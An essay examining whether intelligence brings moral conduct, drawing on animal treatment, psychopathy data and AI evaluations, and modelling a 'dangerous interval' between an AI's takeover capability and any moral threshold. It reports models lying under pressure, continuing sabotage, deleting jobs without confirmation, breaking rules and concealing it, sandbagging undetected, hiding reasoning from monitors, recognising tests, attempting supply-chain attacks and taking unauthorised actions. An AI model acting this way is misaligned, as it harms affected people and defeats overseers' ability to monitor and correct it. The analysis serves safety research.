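How people treat animals is evidence of how intelligent beings treat much less intelligent ones. Most studies of human morality look instead at how people treat their equals. We kill more than a billion pigs a year for food, many after a life crowded indoors, although pigs can feel pain and are at least as clever as dogs. Intelligence has not led people to stop eating pigs, and people have used it to develop the technology to keep and kill them in enormous numbers.

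Intelligence has probably also helped some people care about animals. A cat shows no concern for the mouse it plays with, whereas humans have passed laws against cruelty and some refuse to eat meat. But these people are a minority, and the number of animals on factory farms has grown greatly since the first such laws.

Whether or not killing pigs for food is wrong, the way people treat pigs isn't reassuring for those who hope that a superintelligence would treat us well. If it isn't wrong, because animals matter much less than humans, then it isn't evidence that intelligent beings behave immorally. But an intelligent being could then kill less intelligent ones for minor benefits and still be moral, and a superintelligence might think of us as we think of pigs. If killing pigs is wrong, then most people, including many highly intelligent ones, take part in a serious wrong every day.

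The analogy has limits, since pigs cannot argue with us or make agreements, and they did not create us. An AI trained on human writing would also know far more about our lives than a farmer knows about a pig's, but people's knowledge that pigs suffer has not been enough to protect the pigs.

### Extrapolating beyond humans

Some of the most intelligent people have done terrible things, so if there is a level of intelligence above which all human beings are moral, it must lie above the human range. A threshold that allows some exceptions could be lower, but it is hard to tell from the data where it would be.

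Suppose that 1% of people count as highly psychopathic, and we want to find the IQ at which only one person in 10,000 does. If the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is −0.07 and the relationship stays linear at every IQ, the answer is nearly 400, far above any human's IQ. If the correlation is −0.32, as in the combined raw data, the answer is about 156, which a few people in every hundred thousand reach. A modest uncertainty about the correlation therefore changes the threshold by more than 200 points.

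We also have no good reason to extend the link between intelligence and lower violence in a straight line beyond the human range. IQ scores compare people with each other, so it isn't clear what a score of 400 would mean. If intelligent people commit less violence mainly because they can succeed within the law, the effect might stop or reverse in an agent powerful enough to ignore the law.

A more basic problem is that a trend within one species may not hold between different kinds of minds. Large dogs usually die younger than small dogs, but elephants live much longer than mice. Someone who had studied only dogs would wrongly conclude that elephants die younger than mice.

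Nearly all humans, whatever their intelligence, have evolved to feel some sympathy, guilt and shame, and to care what others think of them. Intelligence may improve people's conduct only by helping them act on these feelings, which an AI might not have.

Psychopaths are the nearest human equivalent of such an AI, so it would help to know whether intelligence makes them behave better. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy shows only how common psychopathic traits are at different levels of intelligence, so it cannot answer this. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* notes that researchers still have to explore how intelligence and these traits combine to affect behavior.

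The human evidence may apply better to AI systems that learn from human writing, if they acquire something like our feelings along with our knowledge. Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025) describes a study of nearly 500,000 Swedish men who had a parent with a criminal conviction. Men with higher cognitive ability were less likely to have a conviction themselves, but so were men with better psychological functioning, which includes coping with stress and cooperating with others. Good conduct in humans therefore goes with other qualities as well as intelligence, and an AI might have the intelligence without those other qualities.

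## What tests of AI models show about capability and moral conduct

Researchers can test AI models more thoroughly than they can test people, because they can expose thousands of copies of a model to the same temptation and compare small and large models from the same developer. More capable models tend to give more human-like answers to moral questions, but they do not consistently behave better when dishonesty or harm would help them finish a task.

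### Answers to moral dilemmas

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of LLMs on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should save if it cannot save everyone. The dilemmas varied nine features, including the characters' age, sex, number and social status. Takemoto measured how much each feature affected a model's choices, and then how far the model's pattern of choices was from the human average.

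Larger models were closer to the human average. If D is the distance from it and S is the model's number of parameters (its weights), the best fit was

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer. To halve the distance, a model would need about 1,000 times as many parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

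Takemoto found no effect of release date after controlling for model size, which is some evidence that newer training methods do not explain the trend. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could easily have missed a gradual change. Most of the models had also been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, so the study does not show what effect size would have without that training.

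A human-like answer is not always a good one. People in the original Moral Machine study tended to favour characters of high social status, so a model that learned to save executives before homeless people would score better. The models also had nothing to gain or lose by their answers, so the results concern moral competence rather than moral conduct. They show slow improvement, with no level of capability at which the models fully match human answers.

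### Preferences in larger models

A model's preferences are closer to its goals than its verdicts on car accidents are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of wording, then tested how well a utility function could predict the choices.

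Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than one per cent of the sampled sets of three options produced a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The more capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the similarity is weak evidence that the models were converging on the moral truth. Some of the preferences were hard to defend. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

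More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Their preference for other kinds of power did not rise or fall with capability. More capable models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed. That fits the argument that intelligent agents will try to preserve their goals, but it does not show that the models would resist retraining.

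A later study, *Incoherent Values?* (2026), disputes the finding about consistency. It used 100 "ladders", in which the options change step by step, to check how often a model's preferences changed steadily in one direction. The table shows the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
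| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made the models more consistent at every size, but the mid-sized model was the most consistent. Consistency may therefore depend on each model's training as well as its size. If small changes to a question change a model's preferences, its answers to forced-choice questions are a poor guide to what it would do.

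### Honesty under pressure

Honesty is easier to test than most moral conduct, because researchers can compare what a model states in different situations. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put models in situations where a false statement about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020 would be useful. They then asked each model neutral questions about the same fact. If the model answered consistently, they treated that answer as its belief. They counted the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

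The benchmark has 1,500 of these cases. Among ten leading models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate about the facts, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but had lower honesty scores, with a correlation of −0.60.

These results clearly illustrate the gap between competence and conduct, although the scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty. A model's honesty score is the share of cases in which it did not lie, including cases where it avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 50 of 100 facts and lies in half of those cases, for a total of 25 lies. A larger model has beliefs about 90 and lies in 40 per cent of those cases, for a total of 36. The larger model scores worse even though it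 lies less often when it knows the truth.

Ren and colleagues think the differences in honesty probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), not only from capability. The comparison mixes models from several developers, so a few careful or careless developers could change the correlation. The models are also old. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Opus 5 lied slightly more on MASK than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, but less than the other models in the comparison. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5, so the more capable model was again not more honest.

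Anthropic also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training. In a surprising number of them, the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In one case, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle because the puzzle looked familiar, then described an analysis it had never done. A less capable model might not have been able to invent a convincing explanation.

### Bad conduct from narrow training

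Developers can also change a model's conduct without changing its size. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They called this "emergent misalignment".

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers in 40.7 per cent of cases, compared with none before. Its honesty on MASK fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The training did not change the model's number of parameters and is unlikely to have removed most of its knowledge or reasoning ability. Therefore, even if a model behaves well at a given level of intelligence, there is no guarantee that a slightly different model at the same level will.

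This finding also gives some support to the idea that good traits go together. If training on bad financial advice can make a model behave badly in general, a limited amount of moral training might make it behave well in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different learning schedules could teach a model the narrow behaviour equally well while leaving it better behaved elsewhere, and found no convincing case. They could also use the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers, so the new behaviour seems to depend on what the model had already learned.

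But the traits do not always change together. In the Llama experiment, researchers adjusted the misaligned model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. Its honesty score rose to as much as 79.4 per cent, well above its score before the harmful training. It still gave misaligned answers in at least 20.8 per cent of cases, more often than before that training.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

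A model could fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or because its behaviour is erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the model's tendency to make the same mistake every time, while variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers calculated the share of total error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.04. Its error is 0.10, and 40 per cent of that is variance. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02, its error is 0.03, but two thirds of that is variance. The larger model is more reliable overall, though a larger share of its error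 comes from inconsistent answers.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, they became more erratic the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

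Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than determined pursuit of a bad goal. That would be somewhat reassuring about a takeover, which presumably requires many steps. An AI that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete a 50-step takeover only about 8 per cent of the time. But an AI that could notice and correct its mistakes would do much better. The experiments support this, since averaging several answers made the models less erratic.

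The study is weaker evidence about morality. Most of its tasks had a correct answer, and the researchers think training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong behaviour on them. They worry that consistent errors would dominate if training did reward the wrong behaviour, as it did for the game-playing agent that circles for points. An AI that acts well on average but occasionally does something terrible would still fall below the moral threshold.

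### Similar capability, different conduct

Tests of the newest models allow a more direct comparison, because developers and governments now examine what models do when they can act for themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage research on AI safety. In one test, it gave each model the record of a task in which the model appeared to have already begun the sabotage, and observed whether the model continued. The first column below shows the results, which Anthropic published. The second column shows how often each model could tell a record of real use from an artificial copy.

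| Model | Continued the sabotage | Picked out the real record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 84% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 95% |

Among the first four models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse. Opus 5 broke this trend. It continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 attempts, about a hundredth of the rate for Mythos 5, although the two models are almost equally capable overall. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

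This is probably the best evidence so far that general capability does not determine conduct. Mythos 5 is better than the other model at exploiting software flaws, but that hardly explains why it would continue sabotage it had apparently begun. Differences in training are a likelier explanation, although the test does not show which ones.

Opus 5 also did better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own tests. The company ran about 3,200 sessions in which another AI tried to draw out bad behaviour, and a third AI scored the results. But Opus 5 was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit restrictions. In one simulated session, it received a reminder to get confirmation before deleting anything. It treated an earlier request to tidy up as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs.

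### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is considerably more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned. The company simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal use and flagged signs of serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. Astra was worse in one respect, searching more often for passwords or other credentials.

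Socket reports that in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. It targeted simulated maintainers of open-source software.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI's tasks came from everyday programming, where a model seldom gains much by causing harm. A model that behaves well there may still cause harm when it has a better opportunity or more to gain. Its behavior in those situations matters more for judging whether it has crossed a moral threshold.

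Comparing models in such a simulation also requires separating willingness from skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs, but the more capable one succeeds in three quarters of its attempts and the other in one quarter. The more capable model would complete an attack in 30 per cent of runs and the other in 10 per cent, although both were equally willing to attack. The distinction matters if we want to know whether intelligence changes a model's motives.

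### Harm outside the simulation

Models have also misbehaved outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and Sol took the other two. These counts alone are not enough to compare how likely each model was to act this way, because they do not include the number of runs each model had.

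It is also unclear how much of this was due to bad intent. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the open internet. Sol's unauthorised actions were attempts to get into the simulated network and complete the challenge. A person who harmed strangers to win a competition would have little excuse, even if the rules were unclear. But the incident looks more like disregard for other people in pursuit of a task than a wish to hurt them or take power.

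Anthropic found a milder version of the same behaviour in its own use of Opus 5. The model tried to get around restrictions to finish a user's task, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses that Anthropic monitored. Even at that rate, a widely used model could do it many times a day.

### Better conduct and greater risk

A more capable model can behave better and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the model was the best aligned it had released but probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also rates Opus 5's risk as very low but higher than that of models before Mythos Preview.

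A newer model can misbehave less often than an older one and still do more harm. If the older model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 sensitive tasks and causes one unit of damage each time, it causes an average of 0.001 units per task. If the newer model does so in only one of every 5,000 tasks but causes 20 units of damage each time, it causes an average of 0.004 units per task, four times as much.

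A developer's risk rating is weak evidence of whether its models are becoming more moral. The rating could rise because models behave worse, because they can do more damage, or because people trust them with more important work. It could also fall because the developer has better safeguards. Developers may also be too confident in their ratings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's reassuring conclusions about that model rest on tests or comparisons that the company's own findings put in doubt, although the paper does not claim that the model is unsafe.

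### Safety training

Developers keep changing how they train models to behave, so newer models usually differ from older ones in both capability and safety training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better conduct partly to changes in its training text and in how the company graded its behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models to follow a document of values and rules that it calls a constitution. If Astra and Opus 5 behave better than earlier models, this training is an obvious explanation.

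Safety training and capability may also affect each other. A more capable model might understand a rule such as "do not mislead people" better and apply it in situations its developers did not foresee. It might also be better at finding an interpretation that permits an action the rule was meant to forbid. Opus 5 did something like this when it used a forbidden method to fetch a web page. It first identified the instruction as unambiguous, then reasoned its way to an interpretation that allowed the method.

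### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better in tests only because it is better at recognising them. In the institute's comparison, Opus 4.7 picked out the real record 72 per cent of the time and Opus 5 did so 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The institute warns that its results may therefore not represent how the models behave in normal use.

Suppose two models never do harm when they recognise a test, but do harm in 10 per cent of all other cases. The first recognises half of all tests, so researchers observe harm in 5 per cent of tests. The second recognises 95 per cent, so they observe harm in 0.5 per cent. The second model appears more moral because its measured rate of harm is a tenth of the first's, but both do harm equally often outside tests.

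Nobody has shown that the ability to recognise tests explains Opus 5's good results. The model picked out real records when researchers asked it to, which is different from checking unprompted whether a situation is real. In the sabotage experiment, where it behaved well, it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.8 per cent of cases. Being able to recognise tests also does not by itself make a model behave well in them, since Mythos 5 was almost as good at telling real records from copies and still continued the sabotage more than any other model.

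But a model's written reasoning is not a complete record. Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and found signs that when Opus 5 fetched the forbidden web page, it was considering how a grader would judge it. The model was not in training at the time. Its internal activity also suggested that it represented its actions as deceptive, and it did not tell the user that it had broken the rule.

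Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it. Because Astra was following instructions, this result doesn't show whether it tends to deceive on its own. But if more capable models are better at hiding bad conduct, the evidence that they behave well becomes weaker when it matters more. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment results.

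### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn much more by training a family of models on the same text with the same methods, varying only their size. Some copies at each size would get identical safety training, and others would get none. A third group would get extra training in a subject such as mathematics, which should make them more capable without teaching them how to treat people.

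The table shows what different explanations predict about moral conduct.

| Explanation | Larger model, no safety training | Extra mathematics, no safety training | Larger model, same safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence improves values | Better | Better | Better |
| Larger models learn more values from human text | Better | No change | Better |
| Larger models learn more from safety training | No change | No change | Better |

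More than one explanation could be true. Researchers would also have to make sure that the mathematical training did not reward cheating, or they would attribute cheating to intelligence when the model had learned it in training.

The models without safety training would be difficult to compare with the others. A model trained only to predict text often does not follow instructions, so researchers would have to teach it to carry out tasks, and almost any examples of good work also teach something about good conduct. At best, researchers could use the same examples for models of every size and leave out anything about honesty, harm or obeying rules.

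Researchers would then have to test conduct in situations where bad behaviour would help the model do its task. For example, a model might be able to finish faster by deleting someone else's files or get a better result by inventing data. The harmful option should be easy enough for the smallest model to carry out, and researchers should count attempts as well as successes. Otherwise, they could mistake a model's inability to do harm for good conduct.

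The situations would also have to give no sign of being tests. Researchers could build them from records of real work and check whether the models could tell them apart from the originals. If the models were right much more than half the time, the experiment would not be ready. The institute and Anthropic have been working on more realistic tests, but a score of 95 per cent shows that they still have far to go with the newest models. Watching models do real work avoids the problem, but ordinary work rarely offers much temptation, and adding temptations that could hurt real users would be reckless.

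A moral threshold is also a claim about the share of agents that are moral, so testing one model many times is not enough. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 models at some level of capability would behave badly, researchers would need to test about 299 independently trained models and find no bad ones, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This might be affordable for small models but not for the largest ones. Giving 299 copies of one large model different final training would be cheaper, but the copies would share any flaws the original had.

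Researchers cannot safely give a model a real chance to take over the world. They would have to fake one, and a model clever enough to take over might also be clever enough to notice that the chance was fake.

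## Where the threshold would lie and what happens before it is reached

If developers cannot safely test whether an AI would take over the world, it would help them to know how intelligent an AI must be to be reliably moral. Putting a number on this would require a good measure of intelligence far above the human level, and nobody has one.

### Measuring intelligence beyond the human range

IQ scores only compare people with each other. If they follow a normal curve, only about one of the world's 8 billion people has an IQ above 195, so a higher score could not rank anyone above more people. An AI with an IQ of 200 and one with an IQ of 1,000 would both be cleverer than every human, but we could not work out from their scores how far apart they were.

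Computing power is easy to measure, but a powerful computer is not necessarily an intelligent one. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who points out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent.

Extra computing power may also just make a mind faster. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction from 2016, imagines an AI as clever as Einstein that has one revolutionary idea every five years. On a computer 200 times as fast, it would have one about every nine days. The ideas would be the same, and presumably so would the AI's morals. Speed could therefore help an AI overpower us without bringing it closer to the moral threshold.

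METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a person, fits a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a periodically updated page of results, covers models released since 2019. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The time horizon is closer to a measure of intelligence than computing power is, because it depends on what a model can do, but the tasks are mostly in software engineering.

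Some questions about the threshold can be answered without a unit of intelligence. For example, we only need to rank AI systems by capability to say whether they would become moral before or after they could overpower humanity. A different scale that kept the same ranking could change the distance between those two levels, but not which comes first.

### How far the scale might extend

Yudkowsky argues that people have a narrow view of intelligence because they deal only with other people. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a long scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor ways. The rest of the scale is for minds far more intelligent than any human.

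The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be much further to the right. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* notes that mice have the same main brain parts as Einstein, so by this reasoning they would be very close to him too. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by brain anatomy, because small anatomical differences can greatly change what an animal can do, as they did between chimpanzees and humans.

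Intelligence far above Einstein's could still be possible. Human brains evolved for tasks like hunting and arguing over meat, as Yudkowsky points out, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. The birth canal may also limit their size, a constraint computers don't have.

*Superintelligence FAQ* uses two invented scales to show how much the spacing between levels of intelligence matters, and warns that real IQ works like neither. On the first, the village idiot scores 60 and Einstein 200, so an AI that gained two points a year would take 70 years to get from one to the other. The second scale gives more weight to how long each step took to evolve. They score 90 and 100 on it, and the AI would take five years. After another five years, it would be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot.

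Aaronson thinks intelligence tends to bring better goals, but he sees that this view has a problem if intelligence can extend far beyond the human range. He expects Yudkowsky to say that the gap between Évariste Galois, a French mathematician who made major discoveries before he died at 20, and the average school bully is microscopic compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. Aaronson does not argue that the gap between Galois and a superintelligence is smaller, and he calls his reply emotional. If it is that large, the moral progress he credits to education is weak evidence about minds far beyond ours, but so are the crimes of brilliant people.

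Bengio raises the possibility that AI will reach a limit because problems become exponentially more complex. Computers might then become as clever as humans and have quicker access to knowledge, but never become superintelligent. If the moral threshold were above that limit, no AI would reach it, but a large number of fast, well-informed AIs might still be able to overpower us.

### The level each route implies

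The table shows where the threshold would be if each of the four routes from intelligence to morality worked as well as it plausibly could. The route through moral knowledge appears twice because its threshold depends on how hard moral truths are to find.

| Route | Location of the threshold | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering what is right | Near human level | The most important moral truths are easy to find, and knowing them outweighs every other motive |
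| Discovering what is right | Far above human level | The important truths are hard to find, or outweigh other motives only in much better minds |
| Being consistent as a rational agent | Far above human level | Agents must respect each other to be consistent, and only nearly perfect reasoners are consistent enough |
| Learning values along with knowledge | No fixed level | Conduct depends on the training method as well as on capability |
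| Gaining from cooperation | None | An AI stops needing to cooperate once it can cheaply remove its partners |

A threshold near human level would be the most useful, but it is also the least plausible. If the claim covers people or digital copies of them and allows no exceptions, human wrongdoers already disprove it. A defender could exclude humans and say that AI would act on its moral knowledge more reliably than people do, but would then need a reason to expect this.

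### The takeover level and the dangerous interval

The takeover level is the capability at which an AI system could overpower humanity if it tried. If the moral threshold is higher, the range between the two is the dangerous interval. An AI in this interval could take over, but is not intelligent enough for its intelligence to reliably make it moral.

The takeover level depends on the world as well as on the AI. *Superintelligence FAQ* points out that a pack of lions would tear apart a lone human with nothing to make tools from, although humans as a species keep lions in zoos. An AI would have our whole civilisation to work with. It could try to persuade people to help it, or break into their computers. Better computer security would raise the takeover level, while robots and computer-controlled weapons would lower it.

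The takeover level might be close to human level, because a thousand copies of a human-level AI, each thinking 200 times as fast as a human, would do 200,000 years' worth of thinking every year. Even if the moral threshold is also near human level, AIs might not reach it before they are able to take over. But Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that one project could improve its AI vastly faster than the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, a single AI would have to overcome rivals with similar abilities, so its takeover level would be higher.

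A moral threshold above the level of intelligence needed for takeover gives us little safety, because an AI that killed everyone and then became moral might regret it but could not undo it. It might also never reach the threshold, since after a takeover it would have no competitors forcing it to become more intelligent. If there is no threshold, AI systems capable of takeover could remain dangerous however intelligent they become.

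AI in the interval could still behave well, because developers might have trained it to care about people or made sure that it gains nothing from attacking them. Our safety would then depend on this work, so developers would have to finish it before their AI reached the takeover level and could not rely on greater intelligence to make the AI moral.

### How long the dangerous interval might last

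Task length allows a rough illustration. Let k be the moral threshold divided by the takeover level, with both expressed as task lengths, and let D be the number of months that task length takes to double. The time between them is

t = D × log₂ k months.

If the chance of disaster is r in each month of the interval, the chance of disaster before AI reaches the threshold is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, AI would take about 13 months to go from the takeover level to a threshold 10 times higher, and about 40 months to reach one 1,000 times higher. If the risk of disaster were 1 per cent a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of disaster before AI reached the threshold would be about 12 per cent in the first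 case and 33 per cent in the second.

Other estimates of the doubling time differ. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a newer figure of about 3.6 months. METR (2026) found a much longer doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, over its whole series of models going back to GPT-2. The table keeps the risk at 1 per cent a month.

| Doubling time | Threshold 10 times beyond | Chance of disaster | Threshold 1,000 times beyond | Chance of disaster |
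|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 11% | 36 months | 30% |
| 4 months | 13 months | 12% | 40 months | 33% |
| 6.4 months | 21 months | 19% | 64 months | 47% |

Because the growth is exponential, a threshold 1,000 times beyond the takeover level takes only three times as long to reach as one 10 times beyond it. The chance of disaster before the threshold is reached depends much more on the monthly risk, which nobody knows, than on how far away the threshold is. At a four-month doubling time, a risk of 0.1 per cent a month would mean about a 1 per cent chance of disaster for the nearer threshold and 4 per cent for the further one. At 5 per cent a month, the chances would be about 49 and 87 per cent.

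The danger could continue after the most advanced AI crossed the threshold. If that AI crosses after 13 months in the dangerous interval and other developers are a year behind, there will be AI in the interval for 25 months. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month, the total chance rises to 22 per cent. The moral AI could reduce this risk by helping to restrain the others, if it were strong enough and people let it.

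### What task length leaves out

Even the measurements of current models are uncertain. Lee reports that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is about 13 times the lower one, which is 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. So the uncertainty about this one model was longer than the shorter dangerous interval in the example.

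METR has since tried to measure longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

AI does much worse on real work than on these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI can do tasks with 80 per cent reliability only if they take no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. His estimates from benchmarks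 are more than 30 times as long.

If the tests exaggerated every task length by the same factor, our illustration would not change, because it uses only the ratio between the two levels and the doubling time. But Naam also finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. If that continues, AI will take longer both to reach the takeover level and to get from there to the moral threshold.

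Task length may also be a better guide to the takeover level than to the moral threshold. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. The original tasks can be scored automatically, which reduces the need for sensible value judgements, and none of them involve other agents. Moral conduct consists largely of value judgements about how to treat others, so a model could become much better at these tasks without becoming any more moral. The tasks are also an imperfect guide to the takeover level, because people would resist a takeover and the tasks don't test how a model handles resistance.

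There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving less than its other abilities. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern competence and do not show how a model would behave. But if AI has to understand difficult moral arguments to become moral, its power might increase faster than its moral insight.

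Suppose the example is changed so that an AI must become 10 times better at moral reasoning after it reaches the takeover level, and this ability doubles only every eight months. The AI would then reach the moral threshold after 27 months instead of 13. The chance of disaster would roughly double, to 24 per cent, even if the monthly risk stayed the same. The monthly risk would probably rise, since the AI would keep getting more powerful.

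### Faster progress and less time for correction

AI now helps to build better AI, which could shorten the dangerous interval. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), says METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. She adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's contribution, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

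Getting through the interval sooner is not necessarily safer, because faster progress may raise the risk in each month. Rodriguez warns that each new generation of AI leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one. Suppose testing a model takes three months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, then by the end of testing the newest model can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the tested model can. If it doubles every two months, the ratio is about 2.8.

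The next table shows three ways speed could affect the risk if the threshold is 1,000 times beyond the takeover level. All the risk figures are invented.

| Source of the risk | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each month | 33% | 18% |
| 4% with each doubling, at either speed | 34% | 34% |
| 4% with each doubling, or 8% if developers have half the time | 34% | 57% |

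Assuming a monthly risk makes sense for dangers that last as long as a powerful AI is running, such as a criminal stealing it. The risk is more likely to come with each doubling if it depends on whether training has given a new model bad goals. In that case, going faster does not reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if developers miss problems they would have found with more time.

Developers can respond by doing more safety work. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, measured in documented working weeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. AI could also speed up this research. But safety research often requires judging what a result means, and AI seems to lag at this.

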